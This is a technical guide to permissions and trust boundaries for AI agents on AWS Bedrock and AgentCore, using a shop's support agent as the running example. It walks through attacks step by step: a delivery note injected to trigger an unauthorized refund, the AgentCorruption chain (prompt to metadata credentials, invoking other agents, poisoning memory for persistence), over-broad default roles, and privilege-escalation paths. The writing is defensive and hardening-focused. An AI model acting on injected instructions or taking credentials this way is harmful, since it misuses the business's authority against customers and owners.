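# Trust boundaries for tool-using AI agents: permissions for functions, sub-agents and cross-account roles

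## How an agent, its tools and its permissions fit together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and with what arguments. A tool is any operation the agent can request, such as a function that looks up a record, an interface that transfers money, or another agent. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into requests to other systems. Those systems must accept or refuse each request. On a cloud platform, they check permissions, which are written rules on which identity may do what to which resource.

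Agents split up roles that older software tended to keep together. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who asked for a task, the component that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different entities. Each handover between them is a trust boundary, where some rule has to determine whether one party should act on another's request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a separate rule for nearly every such handover, all within its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system.

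### The two AWS platforms

AWS offers language models through Amazon Bedrock, and in November 2023 it launched Bedrock Agents on top of that service. A developer describes the agent's tools in an action group, which lists operations and their parameters, and usually supplies a function to carry them out. The product, now called Agents Classic, is in maintenance and has taken no new customers since July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing agents keep running, and AWS has set no end date. Accounts with agent activity in the previous 12 months can still create agents, while others get an access-denied error. The selection of models has been fixed since that date. The API and permission names did not change, so old policies still work.

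The successor is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Developers either declare the agent's model, tools and instructions in a managed "harness" or bring code written in a framework of their choice. Action groups become tools behind a gateway, which authenticates, checks and forwards each call from an agent to a tool. The gateway presents tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to models and calling them. AWS estimates that moving a simple agent to AgentCore takes hours. Agents that hand work to other agents take longer, because the harness can connect one agent to another only as a tool, and anything more elaborate needs custom code.

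The main difference for permissions is who calls the function. On Agents Classic, Bedrock calls it under its own identity, whereas on AgentCore the gateway calls it under a role that the customer owns.

### A support agent in two accounts

An online shop might keep its customer-service systems in AWS account 111111111111 and its payment systems in account 222222222222. An account is a container for resources and identities. The shop's support agent runs in the first account and calls two functions: `lookup_order`, which reads an order from a database table, and `issue_refund`, which pays a customer back. Both are Lambda functions, meaning code that AWS runs on request, so the shop has no server to maintain. The agent also has a code interpreter, a sandbox that runs code written by the model, such as code to add up the refundable items on a long invoice. Later the shop will add a sub-agent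 to check refund requests for fraud. A sub-agent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent.

Refunds happen in the payments account. `issue_refund` has no permissions of its own there, so it has to assume a role called `PaymentsRefundRole` in that account.

A role is an identity that has permissions but no password or lasting access key. A caller allowed to assume the role gets temporary credentials and, according to AWS's *IAM roles*, gives up its own permissions while using them. A session can last up to 12 hours, depending on the role's settings. The limit drops to one hour when a caller uses one role to assume another, as `issue_refund` does.

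Agents and functions also run under roles. A program's execution role is the role whose permissions it uses while it runs (AWS prefers the term "service role" for Bedrock Agents). The shop has three execution roles in the support account: `SupportAgentRole` for the agent, `LookupOrderRole` for one function and `IssueRefundRole` for the other.

Permissions live in policies, which are short structured documents. An identity-based policy belongs to a user or role and lists what that identity may do. A resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a function, and lists who may use it. Every role must also carry a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role; AWS classes it as a resource-based policy, with the role as the resource. The statement that lets `lookup_order` read orders sits in the identity-based policy of `LookupOrderRole`:

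```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "dynamodb:GetItem",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:us-east-1:111111111111:table/Orders"
}
```

DynamoDB is an AWS database service. The long string is an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the identifier AWS gives to each resource, and it contains the service, region, account and table. A resource-based policy also has a `Principal` line for the identity that makes the request, and a statement in any policy can include a `Condition`. AWS's sample policy for a function with a database table allows both reading and writing. `lookup_order` never writes an order, so it needs only one read action and permission to write its own logs.

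### One call from start to finish

A customer types into the shop's chat window, asking where order 4417 is. On Agents Classic, the request then passes through these steps:

| Step | Principal | Policy that decides |
|---|---|---|
| The chat application invokes the agent | The application's role | That role's identity-based policy |
| Bedrock assumes `SupportAgentRole` | `bedrock.amazonaws.com` | The role's trust policy |
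| Bedrock runs the model | `SupportAgentRole` | The role's identity-based policy |
| The model picks `lookup_order` | None | None |
| Bedrock calls the function | `bedrock.amazonaws.com` | The function's resource-based policy |
| Lambda assumes `LookupOrderRole` | `lambda.amazonaws.com` | The role's trust policy |
| The function reads the order | `LookupOrderRole` | The role's identity-based policy |

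The customer has no AWS identity, so they do not appear in the middle column. IAM attributes the request to the chat application.

`bedrock.amazonaws.com` is a service principal, the identity of an AWS service acting in its own name. Bedrock uses it to assume `SupportAgentRole`, then works under that role to prepare the agent's answer. According to AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Agents*, the role needs access to the models, the stored descriptions of the tools, and any knowledge bases (searchable document collections) the agent consults.

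The model then receives the customer's message and the tool descriptions, and chooses a tool by producing the name `lookup_order` with 4417 as the argument. AWS accurately writes that the agent "predicts" which action to invoke. If the message lacks a needed detail, the agent may ask the customer for it or search a knowledge base. IAM plays no part in this choice and can only control what happens before and after it.

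Bedrock then sends the function some metadata and the fields that the model filled in, according to AWS's *Configure Lambda functions to send information that an Amazon Bedrock agent elicits*. The function's policy should name `bedrock.amazonaws.com` as the principal, as the sample policy in AWS's guide to the agent's role does, even though the same guide introduces the policy as a way to give that role access. When an AWS service makes the call, Lambda checks only the resource-based policy, according to AWS's *Lambda resource access permissions*. An administrator who removes permissions from `SupportAgentRole` therefore does not take any function away from the agent. Doing so requires a change to the function's own policy or to the action group.

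Before the code runs, Lambda automatically assumes the function's execution role, provided that the role's trust policy names `lambda.amazonaws.com`, as AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role* requires. The function then requests order 4417 from the database under `LookupOrderRole`. Forward access sessions let some AWS services make onward requests with their caller's permissions, but AWS lists Lambda as not supporting them. The database therefore receives no evidence of who the customer is, or even that an agent was involved. `LookupOrderRole` is allowed to read every order in the table. Only the function's own code can check that order 4417 belongs to the person in the chat.

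The order goes back to Bedrock, which passes it to the model as an "observation". The model then writes an answer or picks another tool. No policy checks the order's text on its way back.

On AgentCore, the agent instead sends its call to the gateway, which checks whether the caller may use it and then calls the function under the gateway's own execution role. AWS's *Set up permissions for AgentCore Gateway* requires an identity-based policy that lets this role invoke the function. The function needs a matching resource-based policy only if the function and the role are in different accounts. A reviewer can therefore find which functions an agent can reach in the functions' policies on Agents Classic and in the gateway role's policy on AgentCore. Because the gateway's role needs permission for every function behind the gateway, security depends heavily on the check of who may call the gateway.

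### How AWS combines the policies

Several policies can apply to one request, and they may conflict. By default, AWS denies any request that no policy allows, except requests from an account's root user, the original login with full access (AWS, 2025). This default is called an implicit deny. An explicit deny is a policy statement that forbids the action. If one applies to the request, it overrides every allow.

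Within one account, a request usually needs only one policy to allow it. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) states that a request succeeds if either the identity-based or the resource-based policy allows it and the other does not mention it. An auditor who reads only the policies on `LookupOrderRole` could therefore miss a storage bucket whose own policy gives that role access.

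Roles themselves are an exception. Even within one account, an identity-based policy that permits a caller to assume a role has no effect unless the role's trust policy also allows that caller. Keys in AWS's encryption service, KMS, work similarly, in that the key's own policy has to allow access.

Some policies limit permissions without granting any. Service control policies limit what the identities in an organization's accounts can do, and resource control policies limit what anyone can do to those accounts' resources. A permissions boundary limits one user or role, and a session policy limits one set of temporary credentials. However, if a resource-based policy in the same account names a specific role session as its principal, AWS allows the request even if the permissions boundary or session policy has no allow for it. An explicit deny still blocks the request, so writing one is safer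 than relying on a missing allow when a limit must hold.

Requests between accounts face a stricter test. AWS evaluates the request once in the caller's account and once in the resource's account, and AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* allows it only if both evaluations do. In the shop, `IssueRefundRole` needs an identity-based policy that allows it to assume `PaymentsRefundRole`, and the trust policy of `PaymentsRefundRole` needs to name `IssueRefundRole`. Without either half, no refund goes out. (If the two accounts belonged to different companies, the trust policy would normally demand an external ID as well, a value that ties the request to one customer.)

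Once `issue_refund` holds the temporary credentials, it counts as a principal of the payments account. The payments account's policies then determine what it can do, and the policies on `IssueRefundRole` no longer apply. The team that owns `PaymentsRefundRole` should write its permissions knowing that nothing in the support account will narrow them.

Bedrock calls functions as the service principal `bedrock.amazonaws.com`, whichever customer's agent it is working for. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* warns that a resource-based policy that trusts a service principal authorizes the service, not the person who configured it. A function that trusts Bedrock without conditions could therefore accept calls that a stranger has set up from another account. A policy can prevent this by testing two condition keys, which are facts about the request. `aws:SourceArn` is the ARN of the resource the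 service is acting for, such as a particular agent, and `aws:SourceAccount` is the ID of the account that owns that resource. With both keys in its policy, `lookup_order` can accept Bedrock's calls only when they are made for the shop's own support agent. The keys don't identify the person or text that triggered the agent.

AWS specifies that these keys exist only when a service principal calls the resource directly. An AgentCore gateway calls the function under a role, so a function policy that requires `aws:SourceArn` would not match its calls. The keys belong in the trust policy of the gateway's role, because the AgentCore service principal itself makes the request to assume that role.

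### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that holds authority and can be induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run the compiler and give it the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it a license to write to any file in that directory.

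The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify which of two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Eventually, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

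Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler drawing its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license, with no way to keep them apart. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. A user would then give the compiler the right to write to a file, and could only give rights that the user had. In AWS, by contrast, an ARN only names a resource, and permission to use that resource is granted separately.

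`lookup_order` is in the same position as the compiler. Its role can read every order, and the order number it receives from outside doesn't show whether the customer is allowed to see that order. A customer who types someone else's order number will see that person's order unless the function checks who owns it.

A programmer can fix that problem by adding the check. The agent is harder to fix, because its decisions come from a model that reads text from many people. Prompt injection is text in a prompt or in retrieved content that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. According to the article, current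 models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. They take in one stream of text and predict what comes next.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which input typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers fixed it with parameterized queries, which keep commands and data separate. David C doubts that models will ever get an equivalent, and calls them "inherently confusable". His argument rests on how models work, and future designs might weaken it. But the defenses available so far, such as marking outside text as data, make attacks harder without ruling them out. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and to focus on safeguards outside the model. IAM policies are one such safeguard, because they allow the same actions whatever the model has just read.

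David C cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this would keep `issue_refund` away from any agent that reads what customers write, which is most of a support agent's work. Surapani and colleagues explain why the rule is so hard to satisfy. A tool needs protection, but it also returns untrusted text, and the agent can act on that text with the authority of the user whose request it is serving.

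Suppose a buyer adds a line to the delivery note on an order, saying that the support team has approved a full refund and that the agent should issue it. The buyer then asks the agent where the parcel is. `lookup_order` returns the order with the note in it, and after reading the note the model may well call `issue_refund`. Every policy along the way allows the payment, because the call comes from Bedrock on behalf of the right agent, `IssueRefundRole` may assume `PaymentsRefundRole`, and `PaymentsRefundRole` may pay refunds. The buyer could also use the note to tell the agent to delete the orders table, but that request would fail because no role on the path has permission to do it.

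## Giving each agent its own role

The delivery-note attack is limited by the permissions of the roles along its path. AWS advises developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. If the support agent shared a role with an agent that prepares payroll reports, anyone who took over the support agent could also read salaries. AWS describes several maturity levels for managing agents' identities. At the lowest, agents and people share some roles, and at the next, each agent has its own.

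### The trust policy

On Agents Classic, the finished trust policy for `SupportAgentRole` looks like this:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Principal": { "Service": "bedrock.amazonaws.com" },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "111111111111" },
      "ArnLike": {
        "aws:SourceArn":
          "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111111111111:agent/SUPPORT123"
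      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`Version` is the version of the policy language, not the date of the policy. `sts:AssumeRole` is the request to assume the role, and `Principal` limits it to Bedrock. Both tests under `Condition` have to pass. `StringEquals` requires the exact account ID. `ArnLike` compares the ARN part by part and allows wildcards. The ARN here has none, so Bedrock can assume the role only when it is working for agent `SUPPORT123`. AWS recommends both conditions but doesn't require them.

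### The role comes before the agent's ID

The shop needs the role to create the agent, but Bedrock assigns the ID `SUPPORT123` only when it creates the agent. AWS's sample policy therefore initially uses `agent/*`, which matches every agent in the account and region. In a note beside the policy, AWS advises replacing the asterisk with the agent's ID afterwards. The agent works equally well without this change, so no error message prompts anyone to make it.

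In *Bedrock'n'role*, a post for the security company Plerion, Grzelak found that the agent builder in AWS's own console leaves `agent/*` in the trust policies of the roles it generates. Roles for knowledge bases had the same kind of wildcard. Roles for Bedrock Flows, another feature of the same service, had the exact ARN, so AWS has a way around the ordering problem in at least one part of Bedrock.

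Grzelak's example is a role that allows an agent to call two particular models. With the wildcard, any other agent in the account could run under that role and call those models too. Agents could also use roles left behind by deleted agents. Grzelak writes that this "isn't a huge deal", because someone first has to reconfigure an agent to use the other role, which an outside attacker can't easily do. He predicts that security tools will wrongly rate the problem as high risk.

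That seems right for roles that only call models. It is less convincing when a role gives access to a knowledge base of internal documents, or when many developers share an account. Whoever reconfigures the agent also needs `iam:PassRole`, the permission to pass a role to an AWS service. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* describes how an attacker who has that permission and can also create AgentCore resources could attach a privileged role to a new resource, invoke it and act with the role's permissions.

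Developers may hold `iam:PassRole` on more roles than their employer realizes. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a guide to the AgentCore starter toolkit, includes a policy for developers that grants this permission on every role whose name starts with `AmazonBedrockAgentCore`. All the roles the toolkit generates have such names. A developer working on a test agent could therefore give it the role of a production agent in the same account. Putting an exact ARN in the production role's trust policy would prevent this, as would limiting `iam:PassRole` to the roles the developer works with.

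AgentCore's sample trust policy is broader than the one for Agents Classic. Its principal is `bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com`, and the source ARN in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* ends with the account ID and an asterisk. This pattern matches any AgentCore resource in the account and region, so a gateway or a code interpreter could also use the agent's role.

For gateways, AWS publishes a narrower pattern, `gateway/gateway-name-*`. The customer chooses the name, so the role can include it before the gateway exists. The log permissions in AWS's runtime sample use the agent's name as a prefix in the same way, which suggests that `runtime/support_agent-*` would work in an agent's trust policy. AWS's sample doesn't show that pattern, so the shop should test it before relying on it. A prefix also matches any later resource whose name begins with the same characters, so the full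 ARN is safer once AgentCore has assigned it.

### The identity-based policy

AWS's sample policy for an Agents Classic role has five statements, and AWS tells developers to omit any that the agent doesn't need. The shop's agent uses one model, one file of tool descriptions and one knowledge base with the returns policy, so it needs three:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
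      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/MODEL_ID"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-agent-tools/support.json",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceAccount": "111111111111" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["bedrock:Retrieve", "bedrock:RetrieveAndGenerate"],
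      "Resource":
        "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111111111111:knowledge-base/RETURNS123"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the agent call a single model. The model's ARN has two colons in a row where the account ID would normally be, because the model does not belong to the customer's account. AWS's toolkit guide wrongly includes the customer's account ID in its example of a restricted policy. A developer who copied that example would probably have a policy that matches no model, and might well go back to an asterisk to get the agent running.

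The second statement gives access to one file in S3, AWS's file storage service. An S3 ARN contains no account ID, so the condition on `aws:ResourceAccount` checks that the bucket holding the file belongs to the shop. The model chooses tools by reading the descriptions in that file, so someone who could substitute another file could give it false descriptions of the tools.

The last statement lets the agent search the returns-policy knowledge base but no others. The role's policy has no Lambda statement because, on Agents Classic, the functions' own policies control calls to them.

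For a more complicated agent, it can be hard to know which permissions to list. AWS recommends starting with none and adding what each task requires. Its IAM Access Analyzer can draft a policy from CloudTrail, the log of requests to AWS. The draft reflects only what the agent did while the log was running, so it can omit permissions for a tool the agent rarely uses and include permissions for calls it didn't need to make. AWS also recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role, which caps the role's permissions even if someone carelessly edits its policy.

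### Agent God Mode

Many developers never write these policies, because AWS's tools generate a role for them. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on the execution role that the AgentCore starter toolkit creates if the developer doesn't name one. The toolkit is a command-line program that deploys an agent along with a memory store and a container image, which packages the agent's code with whatever it needs to run.

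Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode". The generated role had wildcards in four places where it could have named a single resource:

- For memory stores, the wildcard let an agent read or alter the stored conversations of every other agent in the account.
- For code interpreters, it let an agent run code in any interpreter in the account, with the permissions of that interpreter's own role.
- For container images, it let an agent download the code of every other agent, and of unrelated software kept in the same registry.
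- For other agents, it let an agent invoke any of them, including ones with more access than its own.

Reading another agent's memory also required the memory store's ID, which an attacker would struggle to guess. Unit 42 used the image permission to download another agent's image and found the ID in a text file inside it. With that ID, an attacker could copy the agent's conversation history or plant false entries in it. Someone reviewing each permission separately might have considered the memory store reasonably safe. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* later confirmed that all four permissions were exploitable.

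A reader of AWS's documentation would not have learned most of this. The sample execution role in the April 2026 version of AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* includes the wildcard for images but has no permissions for memory stores, code interpreters or other agents. Anyone who wants to know what an agent can do has to check the role in the account, because the role a tool generates may differ from the one in the guide.

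### AgentCorruption

Unit 42's attack began with an agent that the attacker already controlled. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, showed how someone on the internet could get that far. It presented the work, called AgentCorruption, at the SecTor conference in Toronto on October 8, 2026. The series in Zenity Labs' *Security Research* and the account in Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describe an attack that went roughly as follows:

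1. The attacker sends one prompt to a public agent, such as a customer-service chatbot, that has a tool for fetching web pages.
2. The agent uses the tool to contact the metadata service, an internal address from which software on a cloud machine gets its credentials. It returns the temporary credentials of its own execution role to the attacker.
3. The attacker uses the credentials to list and invoke the other agents in the same account and region, including internal ones.
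4. The attacker reads private conversations, downloads the agents' source code, and collects keys and tokens for other services.
5. The attacker changes an agent's long-term memory so that it continues to forward conversations after the original access has ended.

From the third step onward, the attacker could send requests directly to AWS, bypassing the public agent, its instructions and any filters on its output. Only the role's permissions limited what the attacker could do with the credentials. The demonstration stayed within one customer's account, and Spcnet.it found no reports of real attacks that used the method.

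Zenity Labs reported its findings to AWS on December 25, 2025. According to SC Media, AWS had moved AgentCore to a safer version of the metadata service by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September 2026. Spcnet.it reports that AWS then removed the default role's ability to invoke other agents, read their private conversations and retrieve secrets indiscriminately.

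### Software flaws and permission choices

AWS's two repairs fixed different kinds of problem. The old metadata service, IMDSv1, answered any simple request from inside the machine. Its replacement, IMDSv2, first requires a session token, and a basic web-fetching tool usually can't make the type of request needed to get one. An agent could easily be tricked into giving away its credentials because of a software flaw, not because of a policy that a customer had written.

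The permissions chosen for the default role determined what those credentials could do. IAM worked correctly throughout the attack, allowing each request because the role allowed it. Agent God Mode involved no software flaw. Installing updates would not have protected a customer who already had one of these roles, because the role's policy needed to change.

The metadata repair also blocks only one way of getting the credentials. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that AgentCore supplies a role's credentials through a metadata service inside each isolated virtual machine, whether it runs an agent, a code interpreter or a browser. The software inside needs these credentials to call AWS, so an attacker who can run code in the machine can still get them, even with IMDSv2. Until September, an attacker who did this on an agent with the default role had the same broad access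 as before.

BeyondTrust reported a separate case in which the main problem was a software flaw. AgentCore's Python development kit has a helper that installs packages in the code interpreter. In versions 1.1.3 through 1.6.0, a specially written package name could run commands in the interpreter and expose its role's credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. AWS's first fix, in version 1.6.1, was incomplete, and version 1.18.1 fixed the rest. The original flaw and the one left by the first fix both have entries in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities, but Spcnet.it found no entry for AgentCorruption.

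A malicious package name could expose credentials only if the interpreter had an execution role, and the damage depended on what that role allowed. BeyondTrust recommends giving no role to an interpreter whose code doesn't need AWS. The shop's interpreter only adds up invoice items, so it doesn't need a role. Without one, it would have no AWS credentials for an attacker to steal.

### AWS's reply

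AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles have a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. The warning is accurate, and customers can supply their own roles. The toolkit guide has a section on restricting models and images for production, though its example contains an error.

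The reply is weaker as a defense of the default. A developer gets the broad role by leaving out an option, and the toolkit guide advertises this as "Instant Setup". The agent then works, so the developer has little reason to go back to the documentation and find the warning. AWS also added the warning only after Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025.

A first test agent rarely needs to read the memory of every other agent in the account, although broad permissions can be useful during testing, when developers don't yet know what an agent will need. AWS's decision to remove access to other agents' memory in September suggests that the default could have been narrower from the start.

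Changing the default does not by itself change roles that already exist in customers' accounts. The shop should find roles whose names start with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime-` (generated by the toolkit) or `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreRuntimeDefaultServiceRole-` (generated by the console) and read their policies. It may also need to check the metadata settings of older agents, because Spcnet.it describes IMDSv2 as the default for new deployments, while SC Media reports that AgentCore now uses it exclusively.

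AWS has been making automatic roles more common. On August 12, 2026, it released role manager, which creates a role, or reuses an existing one with the required permissions, when someone sets up a supported service in the console (AWS, 2026). It is on by default for accounts created through AWS's new sign-up process. AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager* presents it as a way to get started without configuring IAM by hand. With role manager on, AgentCore attaches a role automatically unless the developer chooses "Customize" to use a different one.

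For Lambda functions, the results can be worse than the roles Unit 42 criticized. In an example on AWS's security blog, role manager gives a function the `PowerUserAccess` policy, which allows almost everything in an account except managing its users and permissions. If the shop created `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` this way, both functions could end up with the same role. `PaymentsRefundRole` would have to trust that shared role for refunds to work, so `lookup_order` could assume `PaymentsRefundRole` too.

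AWS announced another approach, IAM for Agents, on December 1, 2026. It is supposed to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) notes that AWS has yet to explain how these identities will relate to existing roles. Separate identities make agents easier to tell apart, but they won't limit an agent whose role is too broad.

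### Rewriting the support agent's role

Suppose the shop has moved the support agent to AgentCore with the starter toolkit and received the role that Unit 42 described. The agent needs one model, its own image and memory store, the gateway to its two functions, and the code interpreter. It also has to write logs. The following statements replace the default permissions:

```
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
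    "Action": [
      "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/MODEL_ID"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["ecr:BatchGetImage", "ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer"],
    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:ecr:us-east-1:111111111111:repository/support-agent"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ecr:GetAuthorizationToken",
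    "Resource": "*"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent",
      "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
      "bedrock-agentcore:RetrieveMemoryRecords"
    ],
    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:memory/MEMORY_ID"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeGateway",
    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:gateway/GATEWAY_ID"
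  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "bedrock-agentcore:StartCodeInterpreterSession",
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeCodeInterpreter",
      "bedrock-agentcore:StopCodeInterpreterSession"
    ],
    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:code-interpreter-custom/INTERPRETER_ID"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["logs:CreateLogStream", "logs:PutLogEvents"],
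    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:logs:us-east-1:111111111111:log-group:/aws/bedrock-agentcore/runtimes/support_agent-*:log-stream:*"
  }
]
```

The role can also keep the remaining statements for logs, traces and metrics from AWS's sample. The sample lets an agent write to the logs of every agent in the account and region, so the shop's version adds the agent's name to the log path. Otherwise, an attacker could plant misleading entries in another agent's records.

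Only `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken` still has an asterisk as its whole resource, because this action, which provides a login to the image registry, does not accept a narrower one. The login carries only the role's own permissions, so the agent can download only the images that the statement above it allows, which are those in its own repository. The shop could remove image access altogether by using AgentCore's direct deployment, which runs uploaded code without a container image. AWS's sample role for that method has no image permissions.

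The gateway statement works only if the gateway uses IAM to check its callers. AWS runs each gateway under a single execution role, so the support agent should have a gateway with only its own tools behind it. If several agents shared a gateway, their separate roles would isolate them less than they appear to.

An attacker with the agent's credentials would have the following access under each version of the role. The middle column uses the sample role for container images that AWS published as of December 2026.

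| Resource | Toolkit role, as Unit 42 found it | AWS's sample role | Rewritten role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | All those available to the account | All those available to the account | One |
| Memory stores | All agents' | None | The support agent's |
| Code interpreters | All, with their roles' permissions | None | One, with no role |
| Container images | All in the account | All in the account and region | The support agent's |
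| Other agents | All | None | None |

AWS's current sample avoids most of the problems Unit 42 found, but it still exposes every agent's image in the region. Those images can contain source code and settings, like the memory ID the researchers recovered.

The rewritten role doesn't protect the support agent's own data from someone who takes over that agent. The agent's memory store contains conversations with many customers, and IAM allows the role to read any of them. The attacker can also call `lookup_order` and `issue_refund` through the gateway. Narrowing the role further wouldn't make those calls safer unless it took the tools away from the agent, so the functions need their own checks.

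## Finding out what an agent can reach through what it invokes

An agent's policy shows only part of what the agent can do, because the functions, code interpreters and other agents it invokes run under their own roles. For example, the policy on `SupportAgentRole` contains no permission to pay refunds, but the agent can still pay them by calling `issue_refund`. That function runs under `IssueRefundRole`, which can assume `PaymentsRefundRole`.

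### Fixed code and the caller's own code

How much of a role's access the caller gains depends on who writes the code that runs under that role. `lookup_order` runs under a role that can read every order, but each call returns only one to the agent. An attacker who controls the agent could still try thousands of order numbers, so a reviewer should consider what the function would do for every argument it accepts.

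A code interpreter runs whatever code the caller sends, so the caller can use every permission of the interpreter's role. The same goes for a function that accepts a database query or a shell command as an argument and runs it, even if the function's own code never changes.

Anyone with the permission `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` on `issue_refund` could also replace its fixed code with their own, which would then run under `IssueRefundRole`. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a catalog of ways to gain permissions in AWS, lists what else an attacker with this permission needs: an existing function, a role on that function with permissions the attacker lacks, and something that invokes the function after the change. `issue_refund` meets all three conditions, the last because the agent calls it regularly.

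Other agents are harder to classify because an agent's model may refuse a request. But refusals are not dependable, and some requests never reach the model. *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described a flaw in the AgentCore harness that let an authenticated caller insert a forged tool call into a request. The harness then ran the tool without calling the model. AWS has fixed the managed service, but a reviewer should still count every tool an agent has, whatever its model would normally do with it.

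### Drawing the graph

To find everything an agent can reach, draw a graph in which each node is a role and each arrow is a way for one role to use another. Start with the agent's execution role and add an arrow for each of these:

- **Invoke:** the first role may call a component that runs under the second.
- **Assume:** the first role's policy lets it assume the second, and the second's trust policy agrees.
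- **Pass:** the first role may create a component, give it the second role, and then run it.

This step repeats for every role at the end of an arrow until no new roles appear. The agent's reach is the combined permissions of all the roles in the graph, with duplicates counted once. An explicit deny removes an arrow, and so does a service control policy that doesn't allow the action.

Some permissions to invoke a resource are in the resource's own policy, so identity-based policies don't show them all. On Agents Classic, the permission to call a function is in the function's policy. On AgentCore, runtimes (which host agents) and gateways can also have resource-based policies, according to AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A runtime's policy could therefore let in a role whose own policy doesn't mention that runtime.

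Software can draw much of this graph, but it misses some paths. Datadog Security Labs had 65 escalation paths in its catalog at the end of 2025, and 27 of them (42%) were missed by every open-source tool it evaluated. A clean result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that no path exists.

### Counting the support agent's permissions

Suppose the shop once gave its code interpreter a role from an old reporting project so that the agent could open invoices in storage. That role can read, write and delete files in three storage buckets. The fraud-checking sub-agent does not exist yet.

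The numbers below are illustrative. Closely related actions count as one permission, and permissions to invoke or assume don't count because the arrows represent them.

| Role | How the agent reaches it | Permissions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SupportAgentRole` | Runs under it | 3: call the model, read its memory, write its memory | 3 |
| Gateway's role | Invokes the gateway | 0: it has only arrows to the two functions | 3 |
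| `LookupOrderRole` | Calls `lookup_order` through the gateway | 2: read an order, write logs | 5 |
| `IssueRefundRole` | Calls `issue_refund` through the gateway | 4: read the refund limits, mark an order as refunded, email the customer, write logs | 9 |
| `PaymentsRefundRole` | `issue_refund` assumes it | 3: find a payment, refund it, check the refund's status | 12 |
| Interpreter's role | Runs code in the interpreter | 9: read, write and delete files in three buckets | 21 |

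The agent can reach at most 21 permissions, seven times as many as it has itself. An attacker who controls the agent could freely use 12 of them, the agent's own three and the interpreter's nine. The other nine are available only through the code of the two functions.

If the shop replaces the interpreter with one that has no role, the maximum falls from 21 to 12, and the number an attacker could use freely falls from 12 to 3. The agent can still add up an invoice by putting the figures in the code it sends to the interpreter.

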